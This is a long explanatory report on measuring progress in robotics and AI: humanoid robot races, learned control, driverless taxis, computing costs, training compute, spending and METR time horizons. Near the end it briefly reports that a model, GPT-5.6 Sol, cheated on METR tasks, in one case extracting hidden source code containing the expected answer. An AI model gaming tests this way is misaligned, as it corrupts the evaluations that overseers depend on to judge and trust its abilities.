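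More than 100 teams entered the robot half marathon in April 2026. A robot made by the phone company Honor, which English-language reports call either Lightning or Flash, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. That was about 3.2 times as fast as the previous winner and almost seven minutes faster than the human world record.

The rules had changed too. Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) explains that autonomous and remote-controlled robots shared one ranking, but the organisers multiplied the remote-controlled robots' times by 1.2. This penalty decided the race, because it raised the time of the fastest robot, a remote-controlled Honor robot, from 48 minutes and 19 seconds to about 57 minutes and 59 seconds.

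Robots classed as autonomous could still receive physical help from people during the 2026 Beijing half-marathon. The Taiwanese news site 鉅亨網, in *中國人形機器人半馬大爆發！榮耀奪冠破紀錄、速度超越人類跑者* (2026), reports that referees could allow people to change a battery or help a robot that had fallen and couldn't get up. ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) says the winner hit a barricade in the final sprint, fell, and finished after staff made adjustments. ABC Color's *Robots humanoides rebajan casi dos horas tiempo del año pasado* (2026) says instead that the remote-controlled robot fell, about 100 metres from the line. If ECNS is right, the winning robot needed human help to finish its record run.

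One good run can be weak evidence of a robot's reliability. Three days before the race, Unitree's H1 robot covered 1.9 kilometres without remote control in 4 minutes and 13 seconds, a faster pace than the human record for 1,500 metres. During the race it lost its balance and fell, and staff carried it away on a stretcher. To tell whether reliability improved as much as speed, one would need to know what share of the 2026 starters finished, with and without help.

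Robots made similar gains in speed at the World Humanoid Robot Games, which Beijing hosted in August of both years. The times below come from *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, and Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026). The 2026 time for 100 metres is the fastest run before the final, and the others are winning times.

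| Distance | 2025 | 2026 | Speed in 2026 relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.86 s | 2.4 times |
| 400 m | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 2.3 times |
| 1,500 m | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 2.8 times |
| Half marathon | 2 h 40 min | 50 min 26 s | 3.2 times |

An older 100-metre result allows a test for acceleration. In May 2022, Cassie, a two-legged robot developed at Oregon State University, ran the distance in 24.73 seconds. The best speed rose only 15% over the next 39 months, to August 2025, a doubling time of about 16 years. Over the following year, the doubling time was about nine months. This is acceleration in the strict sense, but it rests on only three data points, and the comparison is imperfect because Cassie had no arms or head.

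Running speed is also a narrow measure. The developers of Tiangong Ultra told 新京报 that its joints are powerful enough for a small electric car, and they credited better batteries, electronics and software. The pace of improvement also cannot last long. If the speed over 100 metres rose 2.4-fold every year, robots would run at more than 230 kilometres an hour by August 2028.

### From written plans to learned control

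In 2015, engineers still specified most of what a robot did. Atkeson and colleagues note that most teams had only one plan for each task, with blanks for details such as the size and position of a valve. Programs then calculated the joint movements from a mathematical model of the robot's body. Stanley had already used some machine learning in 2005. Its laser scanners found safe ground nearby, and a program learned what that ground looked like so that it could recognise more of it farther ahead in the camera image.

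Many developers now use simulation to train robots to walk and run. A computer runs thousands of copies of a simulated robot. A neural network receives the joint angles and the tilt of the body, and sends a target position to each motor. Reinforcement learning rewards the network for moving at the right speed and penalises it for falling or wasting energy. Cassie's network trained for the equivalent of a year in about a week.

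Simulations are never exact, and Atkeson and colleagues doubted that more simulated testing would have helped much in 2015, because their models got friction, motor heating and signal delays wrong. Developers have since dealt with much of this problem by randomly varying such quantities during training. A network that works with many amounts of friction is more likely to work with the real amount, even if nobody has measured it.

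Training in simulation has worked better for legs than for hands. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, while an ordinary program worked out which faces to turn. The hand succeeded in 60% of attempts when the cube needed 15 turns, but only 20% when it needed 26. Fingers constantly make and break contact with the cube, and small errors in simulating each contact add up.

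#### A race run, step by step

The Tiangong robots at the August 2026 games combined learned movement with a good deal of preparation. 新京报's *机器人如何完成一场自主奔跑？* (2026) describes how a run works:

1. Before the race, the team builds a three-dimensional map of the arena.
2. When the starting gun fires, an operator hears it and sends the robot a command to run.
3. A distance sensor on the robot's head scans the arena. Software compares the scan with the map and calculates the robot's position to within centimetres.
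4. The robot follows a path planned in advance within its lane. In 2025, most autonomous robots had used cameras to follow the white lines, and many drifted off course.
5. On bends, the smaller model, Tiangong Omni, crouches very low and leans forward with its arms in front of it. It acquired this posture through training in simulation.
6. At the finish, officials tell the operator over an intercom to stop the robot remotely. Crash mats catch any robot that doesn't stop in time.

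In 2025, operators had followed the robots with remote controls, but a year later they could no longer keep up. People still remotely controlled every robot in the 400-metre obstacle final, according to *视频丨从“会走”到“能爬” 机器人400米障碍赛24日完赛* (2026) by 央视新闻, the news service of China's state broadcaster. The final's 16 obstacles included tyres, platforms and a crawling tunnel. Robots could therefore outrun any human on a flat track they had mapped, but people still steered them through obstacles, a task closer to what the Cart attempted alone in 1979.

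#### From pictures and words to movement

Developers increasingly use vision-language-action models for robots that handle objects. These neural networks take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on pictures and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots. In 2023, Google reported about 6,000 trials of one such model, RT-2, which succeeded at 62% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 32% for a predecessor trained on less internet data.

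π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence released in 2025, shows how this works in a kitchen. A person asks the robot to put the dishes in the sink. The model looks at the camera images and first produces a short next step in words, such as "pick up the plate". A second part of the model turns the images, the step and the robot's current position into about one second of movement, made up of 50 successive targets for the arms, grippers and wheels. The robot carries out the movement, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

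Shakey had hand-written rules for each action, so it could prove that a plan would work if its model of the world was correct. π0.5 learns from examples which steps usually follow one another. This lets it work with crumpled cloth and unfamiliar plates, which Shakey's programmers could hardly have described in logical statements, but it cannot prove that its plans will work. Its developers acknowledge that it sometimes opens and closes the same drawer repeatedly and has difficulty with some unfamiliar handles.

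### Robots outside contests

Driverless taxis have the strongest record outside staged settings. Waymo grew out of a Google project first led by the former leader of the Stanley team. In 2020, 15 years after Stanley's win, it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. By February 2026 it said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas.

Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human crash rates in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries. The study covered too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. The US has about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only about 0.7 over those miles. Waymo's cars have since covered more than twice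 the distance studied.

Waymo's cars also rely on detailed maps and on remote staff, who respond to requests from the cars but don't steer them. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for confirmation that some waited at junctions and blocked traffic. The low crash rate is still impressive because it covers millions of ordinary trips that no one chose for a demonstration.

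Humanoid robots have a much shorter record in factories, and most of it comes from the companies that sell them. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina. The forearm failed more often than any other part. Agility Robotics said the same month that its robot Digit had moved 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. These jobs are useful, but they are repetitive and done in fixed places, similar to the Unimate's work in 1961.

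Household work remains much harder. The 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, which Stanford researchers organised, tested programs on 50 household tasks in a simulated home. Teams could train their programs on recordings of people doing the same tasks, but the winner scored only 26%, including credit for partly finished work. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on a real arm in their laboratory. On average, π0 completed somewhat less than half of each task. Newer models may do better on both tests, but a robot with these scores is far from the general-purpose helper that Moravec expected by 2020.

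### The old robots on matched tasks

Three studies tested Stretch, a slim, modern wheeled robot with one arm, on jobs similar to those of Shakey and the Cart.

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet and colleagues, 2023) tested a robot's ability to find objects such as a chair or a plant in six unfamiliar homes. A system that combined learned predictions of where objects were likely to be with ordinary mapping and route planning succeeded about 90% of the time. A single network trained to go directly from images to movement succeeded 77% of the time in simulation but only 23% in the homes, because real images differed too much from simulated ones.

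In *HomeRobot* (Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), a robot had to find a named object and move it from one piece of furniture to another. The basic system succeeded in 20% of real-world trials. *OK-Robot* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) combined existing image-recognition and grasping programs for a similar job in ten real homes. It succeeded in 58.5% of attempts, or 82% when the researchers tidied the rooms first.

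| Task | Machine | Speed | Preparation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get past obstacles | Stanford Cart, 1979 | 4 metres an hour | Room of chairs, no map | Several successes, failures not counted |
| Get past obstacles | Stanley, 2005 | 31 kilometres an hour | Route and speed limits supplied | 5 of 23 vehicles finished |
| Find a named kind of object | Stretch, 2023 | Below walking pace | Unfamiliar home, no map | About 90% |
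| Move a named object | Shakey, about 1971 | Under 1 kilometre in six years | Painted boxes, special lighting, map of the rooms | Filmed success, failures not counted |
| Move a named object | Stretch with HomeRobot, 2023 | Below walking pace | Furnished test apartment | 20% |
| Move a named object | Stretch with OK-Robot, 2024 | Below walking pace | Phone scan of the room | 58.5% |

Robots have improved more at getting around than at handling objects. Their speed in open spaces has risen several thousandfold since the Cart, and they no longer need painted boxes or special floor tiles. But at a success rate of 58.5% per object, a robot asked to move five objects would move all of them only about 7% of the time, so it would still need a person nearby.

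The table can't show whether robots' progress in homes is accelerating. Nobody counted Shakey's failures, and HomeRobot and OK-Robot worked in different rooms with different objects, so the rise from 20% to 58.5% doesn't measure a year's progress on one test. Running speed is the only measure here that shows acceleration, and it depends least on understanding a cluttered room.

### What a demonstration hides

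A film of one success is weak evidence because viewers don't know how many attempts it took. If a robot succeeds 10% of the time, a team that films 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one good take. Boston Dynamics was unusually open about this in 2021, when it released a video of its humanoid Atlas running an obstacle course. The company said that Atlas got one of the vaults right only about half the time during filming.

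Remote operation can mislead viewers even more. In the final of the Avatar XPRIZE, a contest for robots that people control from a distance, the winning team needed only 35 seconds per task, according to *The $10 Million ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition Advanced Immersive Telepresence Systems* (2023). That was not much slower than a person doing the tasks directly. A viewer who didn't know that the rules required a human operator could easily have credited the robot with the operator's skills. At a Tesla event in 2024, humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests, many of whom did not realise at first that staff were helping to control the robots remotely.

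Companies have also started selling robots that can't yet do the advertised work alone. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried 1X's household robot Neo in October 2025, an employee operated it remotely for every chore. It took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Remote operation may be a reasonable way to collect training data, but a recording of it can't show what the robot would do by itself.

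Preparation is harder to notice. Someone watching the August 2026 races could not have seen the map of the arena, and the robot would need a new one to run the same way somewhere else. Atkeson and colleagues, who build robots themselves, wrote, "There is something wrong with robotics." Researchers had produced many convincing videos, they said, but most robots performed poorly when somebody else controlled the test.

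The best remedy is to report every attempt, as the Valkyrie study did. Its record of 19 successes in 33 runs looks worse than a film of one success, but it lets engineers calculate a failure rate and find the causes. Faulty force readings caused six of the failures, and robots stubbing a toe on concrete blocks caused four.

### Brooks on humanoid hands

Brooks, who later co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, doubts that current methods will give humanoids skilful hands. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that developers train robots mostly on what cameras record, while people depend heavily on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which help a person notice when an object slips or bends. He adds that large amounts of data improved speech and image recognition only after engineers had found good ways to capture sound and pictures,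 and that nobody has done the same for touch.

Brooks also considers large walking robots dangerous. They stay upright by pumping energy into their movements, and a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has about eight times the mass. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size one. He expects that successful "humanoids" will eventually have wheels and several kinds of gripper, and will look little like people.

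Some developers have responded by adding touch sensors. Two weeks after his essay, Figure announced a robot with fingertip sensors that it said could detect a force of three grams. Others rely on cameras near the robot's hands, which can show an object slipping or a cloth stretching. They can also argue that people operate robots through many household chores with little or no sense of touch. If an operator can do a chore using only the camera images, the images contain enough information for it, and a better-trained model might be able to do it too.

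This is a good answer for loading a dishwasher and other chores that operators can manage, but not for finding a key in a pocket or fastening a button by feel. In a similar task at the Avatar XPRIZE final, operators had to tell a rough stone from a smooth one without seeing them, and the winning team's operator wore gloves that transmitted touch. Independent tests of the same robot on the same chores, with and without touch, would show how much Brooks's objection matters. Both sides have an interest in the result, since the developers sell humanoids and Brooks's current company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

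## Computing power, spending and research effort over time

AI can improve because engineers find better methods or because companies spend more on the methods they have. Robot races and test scores don't show which of the two caused an improvement, so it helps to look directly at the computation, money and research that go into AI. These inputs are also easier to compare over time, since a FLOP, or an inflation-adjusted dollar, means much the same in every decade.

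### The cost of computation up to 2006

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the Yale economist Nordhaus (2007), has the longest record, with prices and speeds for 253 devices from early calculators to personal computers. The best machines before the Second World War were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person calculating by hand. By 2006 the cost of a given amount of computation had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion after inflation, and nearly all of the fall came after a break in the trend around 1944.

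In his 1998 paper, Moravec claimed that the trend was speeding up. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and apparently every 12 months by the late 1990s. He thought his chart of 150 computers showed signs of "further contractions" in the doubling time. The table compares his figures with Nordhaus's yearly rates, converted into the time it took for the amount of computation a dollar buys to double.

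| Period | Moravec | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 24 months | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 24 months | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 24 months | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 24, then 18 months | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 18 months | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 12 months (late 1990s) | 14 months |

Both series show faster progress at the end of the century than just after the war. But in Nordhaus's figures the doubling time lengthened for four decades and then shortened abruptly in about 1985. He could not explain the slow period. The small slowdown after 1995 is within the margin of error. A single abrupt drop in the doubling time gives much less reason to expect further drops than the smooth sequence of 24, 18 and 12 months.

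In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers warned that chips would soon overheat and that their parts were becoming too small to make reliably. Chip progress then sped up, because laboratories already had solutions that manufacturers had not yet needed. When similar warnings appeared in 1996, Moravec reasonably expected the same thing to happen again.

### Moravec's claim after 2000

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They matched the launch prices of central processors (CPUs), the main chips in ordinary computers, with their scores on four industry tests. Two of the tests measure how fast a computer finishes one task, and two measure how much it gets through when it works on many tasks at once. They also examined graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel and which developers use to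 train AI. Their rates convert to the following doubling times for computation per dollar:

| Period | CPUs, average of four tests | CPUs, many tasks at once (whole numbers) | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 19 months | 14 months | – |
| 2005–2015 | 40 months | 33 months | 25 months (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 21 years | 71 months | 44 months |

The figure of 21 years is misleading, because on one of the four tests the cost of computation rose after 2015. But even on the measure most favourable to modern chips, the doubling time grew fivefold. If it had stayed at 12 months, a dollar would have bought about four million (2^22) times as much computation in 2022 as in 2000. Instead, it bought about 100 times as much on average, and nearly 1,000 times as much on the tests with many tasks.

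Heat was a large part of the problem. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionately less power, so manufacturers could pack more of them onto a chip without overheating it. After that, the speed of individual processors stalled, and manufacturers put several on each chip instead. Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to the mid-2010s in their summary, but by their own figures, CPU prices were already falling only half as fast after 2005.

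AI chips have done better. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, which means performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years). An earlier Epoch AI study found doubling times of 2.07 years for the GPUs that researchers typically used and 2.95 years for the fastest ones.

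This could be a modest acceleration, but the recent series covers only three years, and its growth was uneven. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016. That is 5.2 doublings in about nine years, or one every 1.7 years, so the present pace is probably not new. These figures assume that chips reach the peak speeds on their specification sheets.

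Moravec was wrong to forecast that the doubling time would keep getting shorter. Even for AI chips, it is longer than the 18 months he gave for the 1980s.

### Training compute

Growth in the computation used to train AI models sped up around 2010. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected estimates for 123 notable systems from 1952 onwards. Training compute doubled every 21 months until 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. The earlier figure is based on only 19 systems, but the uncertainty ranges (17 to 29 months and 4.3 to 9 months) do not overlap.

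Estimates from shorter records have differed widely. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found from 15 systems that training compute doubled every 3.4 months. Another researcher found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. Sevilla and colleagues attribute the disagreement to small samples and to the very large models that companies began training in late 2015, which used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time. Training compute for these large models doubled about every ten months, although Sevilla and colleagues were not confident that they form a separate group.

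Growth has been fairly steady since then. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models since 2020 at fivefold a year, with a range of fourfold to sixfold. That range includes 4.4, so the two estimates are consistent with no change in pace.

The rate for 2026 is particularly uncertain because developers have not published training compute for that year's closed models. The largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate is still Grok 4, from 2025. Individual companies can also depart from the trend. Each GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025. Counting only pretraining also misses the computation developers use to improve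 a model through more reinforcement learning or by letting it work longer on each problem.

Developers have raised training compute by using more chips, better chips and longer runs. Epoch AI attributes 40 to 48% of the growth to the number of chips, depending on how many of the largest models it includes. It attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer who starts a very long run will eventually be overtaken by one who waits and starts with better chips and methods. Epoch AI thinks training compute could grow more slowly after 2027 once runs stop getting longer.

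Most of the growth costs money. Epoch AI's dashboard has the cost of training rising 3.5-fold a year, and better chips add about 49%:

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2

This is close to the fivefold growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of it.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Developers also get more performance from each FLOP. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, algorithmic efficiency grows about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues used a different method based on scores from many benchmarks and got higher estimates that were still broadly consistent with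 earlier work.

Researchers combine the two kinds of growth into effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a developer trains one model with 10^26 FLOP and another, a year later, with 5 × 10^26. If methods have become three times as efficient in that time, the second run is equivalent to using 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP with the old methods. Effective compute has therefore grown 15-fold in a year, doubling about every three months. The developer's spending and chips contributed a factor of five, and better methods a factor of three.

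The multiplication assumes that a better method helps by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes this. Earlier research estimated the total gain from better methods at about 22,000-fold in ten years. In small models trained with around 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over the same period. At 2023 levels of computation, 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing LSTMs (older neural networks that read text in order) with transformers, the design behind current language models. Most of the rest came from better balancing model size and the amount of training text.

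If this is right, part of the apparent progress in methods comes from spending, because the new methods give their full benefit only in large training runs. It would also mean that a few inventions produced most of the gain. The average yearly rate would then be a poor forecast for any particular year, because nobody can predict when the next invention comparable to the transformer will arrive. At the small-scale rate of about 1.35-fold a year, effective compute in the example would have grown 7-fold instead of 15-fold. At the top of Ho's 2024 range, it would have grown 26-fold.

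Prices for using finished models have fallen even faster. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers contribute to this drop, so it doesn't reflect better methods alone. The researchers also found that much of the progress in the best scores required more expensive models. A company can therefore offer last year's performance at a fraction of the price while spending more than ever to set a new record.

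### Capital spending and its limits

According to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, AI chip sales have risen steeply, but their percentage growth has slowed. The table's other column shows capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which includes buildings, power equipment and some computers not used for AI.

| Year | AI chip sales (2025 dollars) | Capital spending of the four companies |
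|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | About $250 billion |
| 2025 | $196 billion | $410 billion |
| 2026 | – | $725 billion (planned) |

Chip sales tripled in 2024 and rose 63% in 2025. The capital spending figure for 2026 is the companies' combined plan after first-quarter results (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, 2026). Amazon then raised its own plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, July 2026). Capital spending rose by about two thirds in 2025, so the planned 77% increase would be a slight acceleration. However, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection. That is a doubling about every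 19 months.

Epoch AI reports that the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Its doubling time therefore rose from under five months to nine. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year while the total supply grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the total doubles each year. Starting from 1% of the world's AI computation, the largest run would need all of it within seven years. Long before then, growth in training computation would have to slow or the supply of chips would have to grow faster.

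Money may become a limit sooner. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies can then keep spending by borrowing or using their reserves, but only as long as lenders and shareholders expect the investment to pay off.

Power is already a constraint in some places. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to what New York State uses, and a data centre that needs a gigawatt takes about two years to build. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in late 2025 that the company could end up with chips in storage because it had nowhere to plug them in. Memory chips are scarce too. SK Hynix, a leading manufacturer of the fast memory that AI chips need, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire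 output for 2026.

These shortages may not stop growth soon. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that power and chip production would probably allow training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030. That is 400 times Grok 4's training compute, and developers would reach it in early 2029 if training compute grows fivefold a year.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Spending on research can grow for decades without making progress any faster. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research it took to sustain a given rate of improvement. They defined

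research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. A laboratory that buys an expensive machine therefore counts as having hired the people it could have paid with the same money.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, which amounts to growth of about 35% a year, compounded continuously. The semiconductor industry kept up that pace from 1971 to 2014, but its research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity, or growth per unit of research effort, therefore fell by a factor of 18, an average of nearly 7% a year. The paper also found declines in agriculture and medicine, and it calculated that research productivity across the US economy had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

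The result depends on the choice of scale. A doubling meant 2,300 more transistors for Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 but billions more by 2014, so productivity measured in transistors added per researcher rose sharply. The psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander argued in 2018 that people should have expected steady growth from rising effort, because growth that rose in proportion to the number of researchers would have led to absurd results.

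Transistor counts also miss some of what chip research achieved. Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001, computer performance grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would imply, so Bloom and his co-authors probably understate what the research produced in that period. Since 2000, performance has improved more slowly than Moore's law, according to Coyle and Hampton. Using performance instead of transistor counts would make the recent fall in research productivity look larger.

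Crowding is another possible explanation. Rival companies often do the same research in secret, and a larger field duplicates more work. Each researcher would then achieve less even if good ideas were as plentiful as before. The measure can't distinguish crowding from a shortage of ideas, so the paper's calculation of research effort is better supported than the claim in its title. Whatever the reason, the semiconductor industry needed 18 times the effort to keep up the same pace.

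AI research may be following a similar path. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, received about 1,400 papers in 2013 and more than 12,000 in 2023. If algorithmic efficiency grew at a steady rate over that decade, research productivity, measured as efficiency growth per paper submitted, fell to about 12% of its earlier level. But the number of papers is a crude measure of research effort, and the efficiency estimates are too rough to rule out a rising growth rate.

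Headcount may also soon be a poor measure of research effort. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. If agents do useful research, effort could rise much faster than the number of staff. Analysts already dispute how much of Anthropic's reported speed-up comes from larger inputs.

### Steady progress and faster progress

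Steady progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index may depend on rapidly growing spending. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, while training costs may have grown 3.5-fold a year. The next 14 points may therefore cost more than the last 14, and the trend might not stay steady if budgets stopped growing.

Higher spending can also produce an acceleration by itself. If AI chips keep improving at their current rate, a developer with a fixed budget could double its training compute about every 20 months, almost exactly the rate at which training compute grew from 1952 to 2010. Growth has been much faster since then, mostly because companies have spent more on each training run. They could raise budgets quickly because training had been cheap, but a company that already spends billions of dollars on a run has far less room to raise its budget that quickly again.

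## Benchmark scores over time

Benchmarks directly measure improvement in AI models' abilities, unlike spending and computing power, which are inputs. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, models soon get nearly everything right, and researchers then write a harder benchmark whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are the two main attempts to put early and recent models on one scale.

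### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation in California that evaluates AI models, rates each model by the length of task it can complete, where length means how long the task takes a person. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.
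2. The model attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and people review any runs that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which describes how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it passes 80%.

One can write the curve as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

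where P is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, h the 50% horizon and k the steepness. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. A curve through those two points has a k of about 0.53, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 30%. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about eight seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could change the result.

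A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The model's chance of success varies between two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people who set the times had no previous knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers.

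### From four minutes to a working week

Most values in this table come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last two come from METR and from press reports of its latest update.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
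| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week, on a longer set of tasks |

The horizon rose tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, doubling every 6.3 months. It then rose 18-fold in the 14 months from o1 to Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.4 months. The value for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Lee rightly warns that the apparent leap from GPT-5.2 two months earlier may be a statistical artefact. But even if the true value were only five hours, the doubling time since o1 would be 4.8 months, still shorter than the earlier 6.3.

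METR bases its own estimates on all the leading models in a period instead of two. It first reported a doubling time of about seven months. In January 2026, it released version 1.1 of the measure, with more tasks and new software for running them (METR, 2026).

| Models included | Task set | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Version 1.0 | About 7 months |
| 2019 to late 2025 | Version 1.1 | 6.4 months |
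| 2023 to late 2025 | Version 1.1 | 4.3 months |
| 2024 to late 2025 | Version 1.1 | 2.9 months |
| Update of November 2026 | Extended | 3.6 months |

The doubling time fell from about seven months to three or four, which is acceleration in the strict sense. The November figure is longer than the January figure for models since 2024, so there is no sign that the doubling time has kept shrinking. The two figures are based on different tasks, so the difference isn't good evidence of a slowdown either.

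The measured horizon depends a good deal on the task set. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes under version 1.0 of the task set but 3 hours 34 minutes when METR first published version 1.1. People had completed and timed only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the newer version, and METR relied on estimates for the others.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of its curve-fitting that discourages extreme values. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) puts the effect on recent models' time horizons at up to 20%. The correction probably explains why Todd gives 14 hours for Opus 4.6 and Lee gives 12. A cut of 20% is about a third of a doubling, or roughly one month of progress at the recent pace, so it makes little difference to the longer trend.

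The lack of hard tasks is a more serious limit. To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, but the longest task in version 1.1 takes about 30 hours, according to Todd. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos doesn't show whether progress had sped up again, because the horizon would have reached about 17 hours by April if it had doubled every four months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

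Cheating has also made some results hard to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such runs.

METR extended its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Assuming a 40-hour working week, the rise from Opus 4.6 to Astra corresponds to a doubling about every four months, reasonably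 close to the reported 3.6 months.

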